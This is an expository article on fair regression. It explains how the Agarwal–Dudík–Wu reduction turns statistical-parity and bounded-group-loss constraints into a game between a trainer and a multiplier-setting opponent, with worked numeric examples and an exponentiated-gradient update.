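# Fair Regression as a Two-Player Game: Reducing Group-Fairness Constraints to Ordinary Model Training

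## What is fair regression, and what does the reduction promise?

Fair regression is the problem of predicting a number for each person, such as a grade average or a risk score, as accurately as possible while keeping within a stated limit on how differently groups of people fare. It is part of algorithmic fairness, the branch of machine learning that studies how automated predictions treat groups such as women and men or people of different races. *Fair Regression* (Agarwal, Dudík and Wu, 2019) gives a general method that repeatedly runs an ordinary training routine, unchanged, on altered data until the resulting predictor is close to the most accurate one that respects the limit.

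A university, for example, might predict each applicant's first-year grade average from school records and test results, and give the prediction to admissions staff as a score from 0 to 1. One department admits everyone above 0.6, another interviews everyone above 0.4, and both thresholds may change next year with the number of applicants. Loan officers can use a predicted risk of default similarly. A tool that returned only yes or no would remove the need to choose a threshold, but Agarwal and colleagues point out that practitioners often resist such tools because the tools limit their autonomy. The fairness condition therefore has to hold for the score itself, before anyone knows which thresholds will be used.

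### The prediction problem

The training data are triples $(X, A, Y)$. $X$ holds one person's features, in this case the school record and test results. $A$ is the protected attribute, a group label such as sex or race with respect to which the prediction should be fair, and it takes a small number of values. $Y$ is the outcome scaled to $[0,1]$, for example a four-point grade average divided by four. A predictor $f$ maps $X$ to a number in $[0,1]$. The modeller chooses the family $\mathcal{F}$ that $f$ comes from, such as linear functions or ensembles of decision trees. $X$ may or may not include $A$. If it doesn't, the method needs everyone's group label during training but not when the predictor scores new people.

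A loss $\ell(y,u)$ measures the cost of predicting $u$ when the outcome is $y$. The theory needs a loss that stays between 0 and 1 and is 1-Lipschitz, which means that shifting either number by some amount changes the loss by no more than that amount:

$$|\ell(y,u)-\ell(y',u')| \le |y-y'| + |u-u'|.$$

Half the squared error, $(y-u)^2/2$, qualifies. Its slope in $u$ is $u-y$, which never exceeds 1 in size when both numbers lie in $[0,1]$; without the half, the slope could reach 2. Logistic regression also qualifies after rescaling. Its outcome is yes or no, such as whether an interviewed candidate got an offer, and the score $f(x)$ represents the probability $1/(1+e^{-C(2f(x)-1)})$ with a constant $C>1$. Dividing the usual log loss by $2\log(1+e^C)$ keeps it within bounds. With $C=5$, the scores cover probabilities from about 0.7% to 99.3%. The Lipschitz condition matters most for parity,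 where it allows a finite grid of thresholds to replace a continuous range.

### Parity of scores and a cap on errors

Statistical parity (SP) requires the prediction to be independent of the protected attribute. For a score in $[0,1]$, this means that for every threshold $z$, the share of each group scoring at or above $z$ is the same as in the whole population.

Write $S_a(z)$ for the share of group $a$ that scores $z$ or more, and $S(z)$ for the same share among everyone. SP then demands

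$$S_a(z) = S(z) \quad \text{for every group } a \text{ and every } z\in[0,1].$$

The two readings are equivalent because the shares at all thresholds determine the whole distribution of a score. Any accept-or-reject rule that applies a single threshold to the score therefore also satisfies parity.

Bounded group loss (BGL) concerns errors instead. It sets a cap $\zeta$ on the average loss within each group:

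$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(Y,f(X)) \mid A=a] \le \zeta \quad \text{for every group } a.$$

SP restricts how scores are distributed across groups without using the outcome $Y$, while BGL limits only each group's expected loss, so a predictor can satisfy one and violate the other. Suppose two groups of equal size each contain two kinds of student in equal numbers. The two kinds later earn 0.4 and 0.8 in group 1 and 0.2 and 0.6 in group 2, and the features show which kind each student is. The loss is half the squared error, and BGL caps each group's expected loss at 0.03.

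| Predictor | Scores in group 1 (true 0.4, 0.8) | Scores in group 2 (true 0.2, 0.6) | Share above 0.65 (group 1 / group 2) | Average loss (group 1 / group 2) | SP | BGL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.4, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.6 | 50% / 0% | 0 / 0 | fails | passes |
| Swapped | 0.4, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 | 50% / 50% | 0 / 0.10 | passes | fails |
| Shifted | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.3, 0.7 | 50% / 50% | 0.005 / 0.005 | passes | passes |

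The exact predictor makes no errors, but a cut-off of 0.65 admits half of group 1 and nobody from group 2. At a cut-off of 0.5, it appears fair because it admits half of each group. A method that enforced parity only at 0.5 would accept this predictor, and the disparity would appear only when someone changed the cut-off.

The swapped predictor gives both groups the same set of scores, so it satisfies SP at every threshold, but in group 2 it gives the weaker students the higher scores. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, report both weaknesses of parity from earlier work. Parity rules out perfect prediction whenever the outcome correlates with the protected attribute, and it allows accurate predictions for one group and random ones for another. Whether parity is still a sensible goal depends on the use. The shifted predictor passes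 both tests, and its loss of 0.005 is the lowest any single predictor can reach here under exact parity.

BGL suits cases where the prediction is itself the service, as in speech or face recognition. In lending or hiring, it guards against errors concentrated in one group. BGL caps each group's loss and leaves the well-served groups alone, whereas a rule of equal losses can force a modeller to make predictions worse for everyone else until they match the group that is hardest to predict. If no available predictor gets a group's loss below $\zeta$, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that someone has to collect more data on that group or find more informative features. SP can always be satisfied, because giving everybody the same score meets it, even if that score is useless.

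Deleting the protected attribute from the features guarantees neither property, because other features can carry the same information. Agarwal and colleagues (2018) give the example of zip code, which often correlates with race. If zip code and test results together provide the information the exact predictor uses, the disparity at 0.65 is unchanged.

For BGL, deleting the group label can make matters worse. Suppose 90% of students belong to group 1 and 10% to group 2, and at a given test score group 1 students earn 0.8 while group 2 students earn 0.4, perhaps because they get less support once enrolled. A predictor with the group label can get both right, but one with only the test score must predict the same number for everyone with that score. Least squares gives the average, 0.76. The loss is 0.0008 in group 1 and about 0.065 in group 2, more than twice the cap in the table.

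### Slack and randomised predictors

Exact parity is a severe condition, and a modeller may want to relax it. The slack $\varepsilon_a$ is the departure from parity that the constraint allows group $a$ at any threshold:

$$|S_a(z)-S(z)| \le \varepsilon_a \quad \text{for every } z\in[0,1].$$

Statisticians call the largest such gap the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. For the exact predictor in the table it is 0.25, because at a cut-off of 0.65 half of group 1 and none of group 2 qualify, compared with a quarter of all students. A slack of 0.25 therefore permits the exact predictor, while a slack of 0 pushes the modeller to the shifted one. BGL needs no separate slack because the cap already sets how strict the constraint is. Like the slack, the cap can differ from group to group. Running the method over a range of slacks or caps produces a frontier between fairness and accuracy, which is the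 main use Agarwal and colleagues have in mind. They add that a steep trade-off may point to poor data and call for better data collection, and that in some settings the best intervention may involve no technology.

Both papers connect SP to the "four-fifths rule" of US employment law and present the rule as a requirement. But under the text that the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024) has in force, enforcement agencies will "generally" regard a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The four-fifths rule's legal standing in 2026 is weak. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion of 9 June, judged the guidelines that contain it unconstitutional, though still in effect. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda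 projected a final rule for November that would rescind the guidelines' interpretive portions.

Another difference is that the four-fifths rule compares the groups' rates by ratio, while the slack limits how far each group's rate can be from the overall rate. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 8% of one and 4% of the other clear a high threshold. Each rate is two percentage points from the overall 6%, so a slack of 0.02 permits the gap, even though one rate is half the other. A predictor that satisfies SP exactly also satisfies the four-fifths rule at every threshold, but one that satisfies SP only within a small slack may not.

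For slacks between the extremes, a randomised predictor is often better than a single one. A randomised predictor $Q$ is a probability distribution over the family $\mathcal{F}$, and each prediction uses an $f$ drawn from $Q$. In the table's example, each kind of student makes up half of a group, so the gaps of any single predictor come in steps of 0.25. With a slack of 0.125, a single predictor must therefore achieve exact parity, which means a loss of at least 0.005. Tossing a fair coin between the exact and the shifted predictor gives a gap of exactly 0.125 and a loss of 0.0025. However, two identical applicants can then receive different scores.

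Randomising also makes the problem linear in $Q$, because the loss of $Q$ and its shares above each threshold are averages over the predictors in it. Fair regression under SP then means minimising $\mathrm{loss}(Q)$ over all distributions $Q$ on $\mathcal{F}$, subject to the slack at every threshold. Under BGL, the caps replace the slacks.

### From zero correlation to a general reduction

Earlier methods for fair regression mostly enforced something weaker than statistical parity (SP) or worked only for particular models. According to Agarwal et al., Calders et al. (2013), Johnson et al. (2016) and Komiyama et al. (2018) imposed a few conditions, such as zero correlation between the prediction and the protected attribute, and designed their algorithms for linear least squares.

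Scores can easily have zero correlation with group membership and still violate parity. If everyone in group 1 scores 0.5, while half of group 2 scores 0.1 and half scores 0.9, both groups average 0.5 and the correlation is zero. But at a cut-off of 0.6, half of group 2 qualifies and nobody in group 1 does.

Some work did aim at full independence. Kamishima and colleagues (2012) and Fukuchi and colleagues (2013) fitted probabilistic models under that condition, but without efficient algorithms or statistical guarantees. Pérez-Suay and colleagues (2017) used kernel methods, which fit curved functions with linear algebra. These methods can capture independence, but only for least squares and predictors of the same kernel type. For BGL, Alabi and colleagues (2018) handled very general functions of the group losses, but with a slower algorithm and no statistical guarantee.

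Research on classification, where the prediction is yes or no, had meanwhile taken two approaches to fairness. One built it into particular learning methods, such as support vector machines, and the other treated the learning method as a black box and altered the data beforehand or the predictions afterwards. In 2018 Agarwal and colleagues also treated the learning method as a black box, but called it many times. They showed that training a classifier under any fairness condition expressible as linear inequalities on certain group averages reduces to solving a sequence of ordinary classification problems in which some mistakes are penalized more than others. A reduction in this sense solves a hard problem by repeatedly calling a routine for an easier one.

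The reduction relies on an oracle, a standard training routine that returns the best predictor for a weighted data set and does not account for fairness. Of the three kinds that fair regression can use, one minimises the weighted loss $\sum_i W_i\,\ell(Y_i,f(X_i))$ for whatever loss the modeller chooses, and another does weighted least squares, which most software offers, even when the loss of interest is different.

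The remaining kind is cost-sensitive classification. Each example has a number $C_i$, the cost of predicting 1 minus the cost of predicting 0, and the routine searches for the classifier $h$ that minimizes $\sum_i C_i h(X_i)$. An ordinary weighted classification algorithm can do this if we label each example 0 when $C_i$ is positive and 1 otherwise, and weight it by $|C_i|$. This applies to regression because a score $f(x)$ and a threshold $z$ together define a classifier that predicts 1 when $f(x)\ge z$.

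The example of the students with the uninformative test score shows how reweighting alone can enforce a cap on a group's loss. Plain least squares predicted 0.76 for everyone and left group 2 with a loss of 0.065. If each group 2 student counts 5.7 times, the same least-squares routine predicts about 0.645, which lowers group 2's loss to the cap of 0.03 and raises group 1's to 0.012. A modeller could find that weight by trial and error with one feature value and two groups, but many groups, or a parity constraint at every threshold, require a systematic search. The reduction sets up this search as a game in which an opposing player raises the penalty on whichever constraints the current predictor violates.

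In 2019, Agarwal and colleagues extended this scheme from yes-or-no answers to real-valued predictions. The extension is fairly direct for BGL, because the constraints use the same loss as the objective. It was harder for SP, because SP imposes a constraint at each of uncountably many thresholds. Their results cover any Lipschitz loss and any family of predictors of limited complexity. In many of these cases, their method was the first with a performance guarantee.

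The promise holds only if the oracle returns the best predictor for the data it receives. In that case, after a bounded number of oracle calls, the algorithm returns a randomised predictor that, with high probability, has a loss close to that of the best one within the limits and exceeds the permitted slack or cap by at most a small margin. This margin shrinks as the number of examples from the group in question grows. If no randomised predictor from the chosen family can meet the caps of BGL, the algorithm may return nothing. When it does return nothing, the caps are impossible to meet within that family, with the same high probability.

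## How does a fairness constraint become a second player?

An oracle cannot handle a side condition such as "keep group b's average loss below 0.30", so the reduction has to express the condition as part of the loss. The standard way to do this is with the Lagrangian, which adds a penalty for every violation.

Take bounded group loss (BGL) first, and write $\mathrm{loss}_a(Q)$ for the average loss of a randomised predictor $Q$ within group $a$. The constrained problem is

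$$\min_Q\ \mathrm{loss}(Q)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{loss}_a(Q)\le\zeta_a\ \text{ for every group } a.$$

The Lagrangian gives each constraint a multiplier $\lambda_a\ge 0$ and adds the priced violations to the loss:

$$L(Q,\lambda)=\mathrm{loss}(Q)+\sum_a\lambda_a\big(\mathrm{loss}_a(Q)-\zeta_a\big).$$

Suppose a trainer chooses $Q$, and an opponent who sees $Q$ then picks the multipliers that make $L$ as large as possible. If some group's loss exceeds its cap, the opponent can raise that group's multiplier without end, and $L$ grows without end too. If every cap holds, each bracket is zero or negative, so the opponent can do no better than to set all multipliers to zero, which leaves $L=\mathrm{loss}(Q)$. Hence

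$$\max_{\lambda\ge 0}L(Q,\lambda)=\begin{cases}\mathrm{loss}(Q) & \text{if } Q \text{ meets every cap,}\\ \infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If some $Q$ meets the caps, a trainer who minimises this quantity will avoid the infinite values and so solve the original problem. The opponent now enforces the constraints, so the trainer doesn't have to impose them directly. This is a zero-sum game in which the trainer tries to minimise $L$ and the opponent tries to maximise it. Statistical parity (SP) fits the same form, with two multipliers for each group and threshold, one for a share that is too high and one for a share that is too low, but the number of thresholds must first be made finite.

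The trainer's half of the game is ordinary training. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, study the same problem of capped group losses as a game between a "learner" and a "regulator", and they rearrange the Lagrangian by group. If group $a$ makes up a share $p_a$ of the data and the groups don't overlap,

$$L(Q,\lambda)=\sum_a(p_a+\lambda_a)\,\mathrm{loss}_a(Q)-\sum_a\lambda_a\zeta_a.$$

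For fixed multipliers, the last sum is constant. The remaining terms form a weighted loss in which each member of group $a$ has weight $1+\lambda_a/p_a$, and one oracle call minimises this loss.

### Two predictors and one cap

A family of two predictors is enough to show the whole mechanism. Group a is 80% of the data and group b is 20%. Only group b has a cap, at 0.30, so there is a single multiplier $\lambda$.

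| Predictor | Loss on a | Loss on b | Overall loss | Payoff $L$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.16 | $0.16+0.10\lambda$ |
| $f_2$ | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.28 | $0.28-0.10\lambda$ |
| Half $f_1$, half $f_2$ | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.22 | $0.22$ |

The more accurate predictor, $f_1$, violates the cap, so the best single predictor that meets it is $f_2$, with an overall loss of 0.28. A randomised predictor that draws $f_1$ with probability $q$ and $f_2$ otherwise has a loss of $0.20+0.20q$ on group b and $0.28-0.12q$ overall. The cap allows $q$ up to one half, which gives an overall loss of 0.22.

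The multiplier that goes with this mix is 0.6. At that value, $f_1$, $f_2$ and any mixture of them all give a payoff of 0.22, so the trainer gains nothing by switching. The opposing player gains nothing by changing the multiplier either, because the half-and-half mix puts group b exactly on its cap, which keeps the payoff at 0.22 whatever the multiplier. A pair of moves like this is an equilibrium of the game, or a saddle point of $L$. At any other multiplier, the trainer could lower the payoff by abandoning the mix. For example, switching to $f_1$ at 0.5 or to $f_2$ at 0.7 would lower it to 0.21.

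A multiplier of 0.6 gives each member of group b a training weight of $1+0.6/0.2=4$. Group b is a quarter the size of group a, so the two groups then have the same total weight.

### Why the order of moves stops mattering

In the derivation, the opponent responds to the trainer. The algorithm also needs the trainer to respond to the opponent, because an oracle can train only once the weights are known. The order generally matters because the player who moves second has the advantage.

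In the example, if the trainer must choose a single predictor, the order of play changes its loss by 0.06. If the trainer moves first, the opponent can answer $f_1$ with an unlimited multiplier, so the trainer picks $f_2$ and its loss is 0.28. If the opponent moves first, its best multiplier is 0.6 and the trainer's loss is only 0.22. No pair of moves is stable. Against $f_1$ the opponent raises the multiplier, the trainer answers with $f_2$, the opponent drops the multiplier to zero, and the trainer goes back to $f_1$. Randomising removes the gap, because a trainer who moves first can choose the half-and-half mix and keep its loss at 0.22 regardless of the reply.

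Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 covers the general case. It guarantees that

$$\min_Q\max_\lambda L(Q,\lambda)=\max_\lambda\min_Q L(Q,\lambda)$$

if the payoff is linear in each player's move and both sets of moves are convex, closed and bounded. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members. A family of predictors usually fails this test in the sense that matters here: averaging the parameters of two good neural networks can produce a bad one. Distributions over predictors pass it. A coin toss between two distributions is again a distribution, and its payoff is exactly the average of theirs,

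$$L(Q,\lambda)=\sum_f Q(f)\,L(f,\lambda).$$

So the payoff is linear in $Q$ even if the loss is a very irregular function of the model's parameters. For fixed $Q$, it is also linear in the multipliers. Agarwal and colleagues used these two facts in their 2018 paper to obtain the saddle point for classification. Their 2019 proof for BGL could reuse the earlier optimisation analysis because, as they note, that analysis relies only on linearity and on bounded losses and constraints.

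*Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan, 2018) gives an example in which the game has no equilibrium without randomisation. The trainer minimises a strictly concave objective over a rectangle, and three linear constraints restrict the permitted points to a triangle inside it. For any multipliers, the trainer's best reply is a corner of the rectangle, and every corner violates a constraint. A training procedure that looks for a single stable model therefore has no equilibrium to converge to. The paper also proves that, under mild continuity conditions, a game with $m$ constraints has an equilibrium in which the trainer mixes at most $m+1$ models and the multipliers are fixed. With one cap, the trainer needs at most two predictors, as in the example.

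### The multiplier cap

One condition of the theorem is still missing. Multipliers that can grow forever do not form a bounded set, and a rule for adjusting them round by round has no useful guarantee when the stakes are unlimited. Agarwal and colleagues therefore restrict their total to a multiplier cap $B$:

$$\lambda_a\ge 0,\qquad \sum_a\lambda_a\le B.$$

The opponent's best response is now easy to state. If every constraint holds, set all multipliers to zero; otherwise put the whole of $B$ on the constraint with the largest violation. The trainer who moves first thus minimises

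$$\mathrm{loss}(Q)+B\cdot\max\Big\{0,\ \max_a\big(\mathrm{loss}_a(Q)-\zeta_a\big)\Big\},$$

and a violation that used to cost infinitely much has a finite price. If $B$ is too low, the trainer will pay it. With $B=0.5$ in the example, playing $f_1$ costs $0.16+0.05=0.21$, less than the 0.22 of the fair mix, so the trainer plays $f_1$ every time and group b's loss stays at 0.40. Any $B$ above 0.6 makes the half-and-half mix the trainer's only best choice, and then the restriction costs nothing at the exact equilibrium.

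Nobody knows the penalty weight of 0.6 in advance, but Diana and colleagues argue that a finite weight can always deter large violations. With a weight of $1/\epsilon$, exceeding a cap by more than $\epsilon$ adds more than 1 to the payoff. Since all losses lie between 0 and 1, any predictor that meets the caps has a lower payoff. A higher $B$ therefore leaves less room for violations but requires more rounds of play, and the sensible choice depends on how precisely violations can be measured from the data.

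Agarwal and colleagues point out that, because the multiplier is capped, the game always has a saddle point, even if no predictor meets the BGL caps. Suppose the modeller lowers group b's cap to 0.15, which neither predictor meets. For any $B$ above 0.6, the trainer then plays $f_2$ and the opponent sets $\lambda=B$, so at equilibrium group b's loss is still 0.05 over its cap. Since reaching an equilibrium doesn't prove that the constraints are met, the algorithm for BGL checks the group losses separately before it returns anything.

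### Close enough to equilibrium

Repeated play only approaches the saddle point, so the theory needs a measure of closeness. A pair $(\hat Q,\hat\lambda)$ is a $\nu$-approximate saddle point if neither player can gain more than $\nu$ by changing their own move:

$$L(\hat Q,\hat\lambda)\le L(Q,\hat\lambda)+\nu\quad\text{for every } Q,$$
$$L(\hat Q,\hat\lambda)\ge L(\hat Q,\lambda)-\nu\quad\text{for every permitted } \lambda.$$

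Suppose $B=2$ in the example, the trainer draws $f_1$ with probability 0.52 instead of 0.50, and the multiplier is 0.65 instead of 0.60. The overall loss is 0.2176, group b exceeds its cap by 0.004, and the payoff is 0.2202. The trainer could lower the payoff by 0.0052, to 0.2150, by switching to $f_2$. The opponent could increase it by 0.0054, to 0.2256, by raising the multiplier to 2. The pair is therefore a $\nu$-approximate saddle point for any $\nu$ of at least 0.0054.

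Checking these two deviations is enough. Because $L$ is linear in $Q$, no randomised reply can beat the best single predictor, which one oracle call finds. Comparing the violations gives the opponent's best reply. A program can therefore compute how far its current pair is from equilibrium without knowing the equilibrium itself.

### What the multiplier measures

Economists call a multiplier a shadow price, the amount by which the best attainable result would improve if a constraint were slightly looser. In the example the lowest overall loss under a cap $\zeta$ on group b is

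$$0.40-0.6\,\zeta\qquad\text{for } 0.20\le\zeta\le 0.40.$$

Loosening the cap from 0.30 to 0.31 lets the trainer draw $f_1$ with probability 0.55, and the overall loss falls from 0.220 to 0.214. The loss therefore falls by 0.6 per unit increase in the cap, which equals the multiplier. Group a makes up 80% of the data and group b 20%, so when group b's loss rises by 0.01 and group a's falls by 0.01, the overall loss changes by $0.2\times 0.01-0.8\times 0.01=-0.006$.

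When the cap is above 0.40, $f_1$ satisfies it and the multiplier is zero. According to *Everywhere Learning* (2026), a larger multiplier indicates that relaxing the constraint has a larger effect, and a zero multiplier indicates that relaxing it has no effect. At a corner of the trade-off curve, more than one multiplier may be an equilibrium. With the cap at exactly 0.40, loosening it does not reduce the loss but tightening it raises the loss by 0.6 per unit, so any multiplier from 0 to 0.6 is an equilibrium.

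A modeller can use the multipliers to see which group's cap reduces accuracy the most, but not to judge whether the cap is worth it. Whether 0.6 is low or high depends on what an error does to a person in group b.

### Why a fixed penalty is not enough

In the example, skipping the game and instead adding $c\cdot\mathrm{loss}_b$ to the training loss, with the weight $c$ tuned by hand, fails for every $c$. The penalised loss is $0.16+0.40c$ for $f_1$ and $0.28+0.20c$ for $f_2$. The oracle therefore returns $f_1$ when $c$ is below 0.6, which puts group b over its cap, and $f_2$ when $c$ is above 0.6, which more than meets the cap but has a training loss of 0.28. At the correct multiplier, 0.6, the oracle may return either model, and the penalised loss does not identify the right mix because it is 0.40 for every mixture.

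Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a continuous example of the same failure. The task is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x\le\epsilon$. The best permitted point is $x=\arcsin\epsilon$, but minimising $\cos x+c\sin x$ with a fixed weight $c$ leads to $\pi/2$ for every $c<1$ and to 0 for every $c>1$. With $\epsilon=0.6$, the best single point gives $\cos x=0.8$. Choosing $\pi/2$ with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise meets the constraint on average and lowers the average of $\cos x$ to 0.4. Randomising makes every point on the straight line between the two extreme points achievable, but a fixed weight cannot select a particular point between them.

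A fixed weight works when the trade-off curve has the right shape, but it can be hard to find. The weight of 5.7 in the earlier test-score example, which corresponds to a multiplier of 0.47, worked because the predictor could be any number and the squared loss was strictly convex. Ramirez and colleagues tested 20 penalty weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, on a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to reach 70%. None met the target. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for a multiplier that adjusts during training, 15 met it, with 84% accuracy against 74% for the fixed weight that came closest. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable weight, so the experiment suggests that tuning is difficult but does not prove it impossible in this case.

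They also accept that a penalty can be better when fairness is a preference with no clear threshold. Where a threshold exists, they object that a penalty weight hides it, because someone can relax the requirement by lowering the weight, and the change looks like routine tuning. An outsider can check a cap of 0.30 on group b's loss.

The game reaches the half-and-half mix because its multiplier changes from round to round. The multiplier rises when the oracle returns $f_1$, which violates group b's constraint, and falls when the oracle returns $f_2$, which satisfies the constraint with room to spare. The trainer therefore alternates between the two predictors, and the frequency of each over many rounds gives its probability in the mix. No single weight can produce these probabilities.

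## What happens in each round when every group's error is capped?

The algorithm needs a rule for changing the opposing player's multipliers after each round. Agarwal and colleagues use exponentiated gradient (EG), an update that Kivinen and Warmuth published in 1997. The trainer doesn't need an update rule because it always plays its best response, which can be found with one oracle call.

For bounded group loss (BGL), the modeller supplies the training data, a cap $\zeta_a$ for each group (loosened slightly to allow for sampling error), the multiplier cap $B$ and a threshold $\nu$ for how close to equilibrium the result must be. The algorithm keeps a score $\theta_a$ for each group, starting at zero. Round $t$ then has five steps.

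1. Convert the scores into multipliers:
$$\lambda_{t,a}=B\,\frac{\exp(\theta_{t,a})}{1+\sum_{a'}\exp(\theta_{t,a'})}.$$
2. Call the oracle to find $f_t$, the trainer's best response to these multipliers.
3. Average both players' moves so far. $\hat Q_t$ draws one of $f_1,\dots,f_t$ with equal probability, and $\hat\lambda_t$ is the mean of $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_t$.
4. Compute the suboptimality $\nu_t$, the larger of the two players' possible gains from deviating from this average play:
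$$\nu_t=\max\Big\{\max_\lambda L(\hat Q_t,\lambda)-L(\hat Q_t,\hat\lambda_t),\;\; L(\hat Q_t,\hat\lambda_t)-\min_f L(f,\hat\lambda_t)\Big\}.$$
If $\nu_t$ is below $\nu$, stop, and return $\hat Q_t$ if it passes a final check of the group losses.
5. Otherwise, raise each score by the learning rate $\eta$ times the violation, and start the next round:
$$\theta_{t+1,a}=\theta_{t,a}+\eta\,\big(\mathrm{loss}_a(f_t)-\zeta_a\big).$$

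The check in step 4 needs a separate oracle call, because the best response to the average multipliers may differ from $f_t$. Each round therefore takes two training runs.

Step 5 uses the violation of the latest predictor, not of the average. This violation is negative when the group's loss is below its cap. Since the scores start at zero, $\theta_a$ is always $\eta$ times the sum of group $a$'s violations so far. If a group is 0.1 over its cap in one round and 0.1 under it in the next, its score returns to what it was before those two rounds.

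### From scores to multipliers

Adding $\eta\times\text{violation}$ to $\theta_a$ in step 5 multiplies group $a$'s weight in the formula of step 1, $w_a=\exp(\theta_a)$, by $\exp(\eta\times\text{violation})$. Step 1 then rescales the weights so that the multipliers fit under $B$. In their 2018 paper, Agarwal and colleagues note that this rule is equivalent to Hedge, a 1997 method of Freund and Schapire for dividing a stake among options whose payoffs become known only afterwards. Here, the opposing player's stake is $B$, and the options are the constraints.

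In the 2018 proof, the 1 in the denominator represents a dummy constraint whose violation is always zero, so its score stays at 0 and its weight at $\exp(0)=1$. The real multipliers and the dummy's share always add up to $B$, but the dummy's share adds nothing to the trainer's objective. When every group is well below its cap, the real multipliers shrink towards zero and the dummy's share approaches $B$. If a group keeps exceeding its cap, its multiplier grows and the dummy's share shrinks.

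Without the dummy, the total pressure would be $B$ in every round, even when every cap is met. With a single cap, for example, the formula would reduce to $\lambda=B\exp(\theta)/\exp(\theta)=B$, so the multiplier could never change.

Because the total is fixed, a larger share for one group leaves less for the others. A small example from *Reductions*, part of the user guide for Fairlearn, an open-source Python library that implements the method, can illustrate this. Its data set has two people from group a and two from group b. Its predictor has an average absolute error of 0.05 on group a and 0.50 on group b, and the cap is 0.10 for both. Suppose $B=2$, $\eta=5$, and the oracle returned this predictor in the first round.

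| | Group a | Group b | Dummy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of $B$ in round 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Violation | −0.05 | +0.40 | 0 |
| New score | −0.25 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Share of $B$ in round 2 | 0.170 | 1.612 | 0.218 |

Group a's multiplier falls by three quarters, although its score has hardly changed. Most of the drop occurs because group b's share of the stake grows. If group b's score had stayed at zero, group a's multiplier would have fallen only to 0.561.

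### The best response as one training call

For given multipliers, the trainer's best response minimises the weighted loss derived earlier. Written out over the $n$ people in the training data, with $p_a$ as group $a$'s share of them, it is

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(1+\frac{\lambda_{A_i}}{p_{A_i}}\Big)\,\ell(Y_i,f(X_i)),$$

which has exactly the form that the oracle accepts. Each example has a weight of 1 from the overall loss and an additional $\lambda_a/p_a$ from its group's constraint. The division by $p_a$ arises because a group's average loss covers only $np_a$ people.

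The caps do not appear in this formula and affect training only through the scores, which determine the next round's multipliers. In regression, Fairlearn keeps the original target values and passes only new weights to the training routine, whereas in classification it may also flip labels. The routine needs fit and predict functions and must accept sample weights.

As a result, a multiplier adds the same total weight, $n\lambda_a$, to a group of any size, so each person in a smaller group gets more of it. With $B=2$, a person can count for at most 11 ordinary examples if their group makes up 20% of the data, and at most 201 if it makes up 1%. A few unusual people in a very small group can therefore have a large effect on the predictor.

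The same weighting works for groups that overlap, such as women and people over 60. A person who belongs to several capped groups gets the extra weight from each. Diana and colleagues see this as an advantage over training a separate model for every group, which requires groups that don't overlap and needs the group label at prediction time.

A cap can also apply to only part of a group. In *Fair Federated Learning via Bounded Group Loss* (2022), Hu, Wu and Smith define a conditional version of BGL with one cap for each combination of group and outcome. A lender could use it to limit the average loss among applicants from each group who repaid. The algorithm needs one multiplier per combination, and $p_a$ becomes the share of the data in that combination. Meeting these caps is harder than meeting BGL. A model that meets them also satisfies BGL, with each group's cap equal to the average of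 its conditional caps, weighted by how common each outcome is in the group.

Computing the exact best response requires a training routine with access to all the data. Hu and colleagues worked on federated learning, where the data stay with separate organisations such as hospitals or schools. They judged an exact best response infeasible in general in that setting. In their version, each organisation takes gradient steps on its own data and a central server combines the results. The exponential update of the multipliers stays the same.

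### Five rounds with two predictors

The earlier two-predictor example illustrates these steps. Predictor $f_1$ has an overall loss of 0.16 and exceeds group b's cap by 0.10, while $f_2$ has an overall loss of 0.28 and is 0.10 below the cap. The oracle returns $f_1$ when $\lambda$ is below 0.6 and $f_2$ when it is above. Let $B=2$ and $\eta=5$, so each round moves the score up or down by 0.5.

| Round | Score $\theta$ | Multiplier $\lambda$ | Weight per member of b | Payoff of $f_1$ | Payoff of $f_2$ | Oracle returns | Share of $f_2$ so far | Suboptimality $\nu_t$ |
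|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 6.00 | 0.260 | 0.180 | $f_2$ | 100% | 0.100 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.755 | 4.78 | 0.236 | 0.204 | $f_2$ | 100% | 0.088 |
| 3 | −1.0 | 0.538 | 3.69 | 0.214 | 0.226 | $f_1$ | 67% | 0.025 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0.755 | 4.78 | 0.236 | 0.204 | $f_2$ | 75% | 0.038 |
| 5 | −1.0 | 0.538 | 3.69 | 0.214 | 0.226 | $f_1$ | 60% | 0.014 |

The only real constraint starts with a score of zero, which gives it half the stake, so the first multiplier is 1. With this multiplier, the oracle returns $f_2$, whose error on group b is below the cap, so the multiplier drops. The oracle still returns $f_2$. A second drop takes the multiplier below 0.6, and the oracle switches to $f_1$. Since $f_1$ violates the cap, the multiplier rises again, and the two predictors alternate from then on.

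After five rounds, the average play is a mix of 60% $f_2$ and 40% $f_1$. Its overall loss is $0.6\times0.28+0.4\times0.16=0.232$, and group b's loss is 0.28. The best mix is half and half, which has an overall loss of 0.220 and puts group b's loss exactly at the cap of 0.30, so the algorithm is still holding group b's loss a little lower than it needs to.

The average multiplier is 0.717 and the payoff of average play is $0.232-0.02\times0.717\approx0.2177$. The mix satisfies the cap with 0.02 to spare, so the opposing player could raise the payoff to 0.232 by dropping the multiplier to zero, a gain of 0.0143. The trainer could lower it to 0.2083 by switching entirely to $f_2$, a gain of 0.0094. The suboptimality is the larger gain, about 0.014. With a threshold of $\nu=0.02$, the algorithm would stop here.

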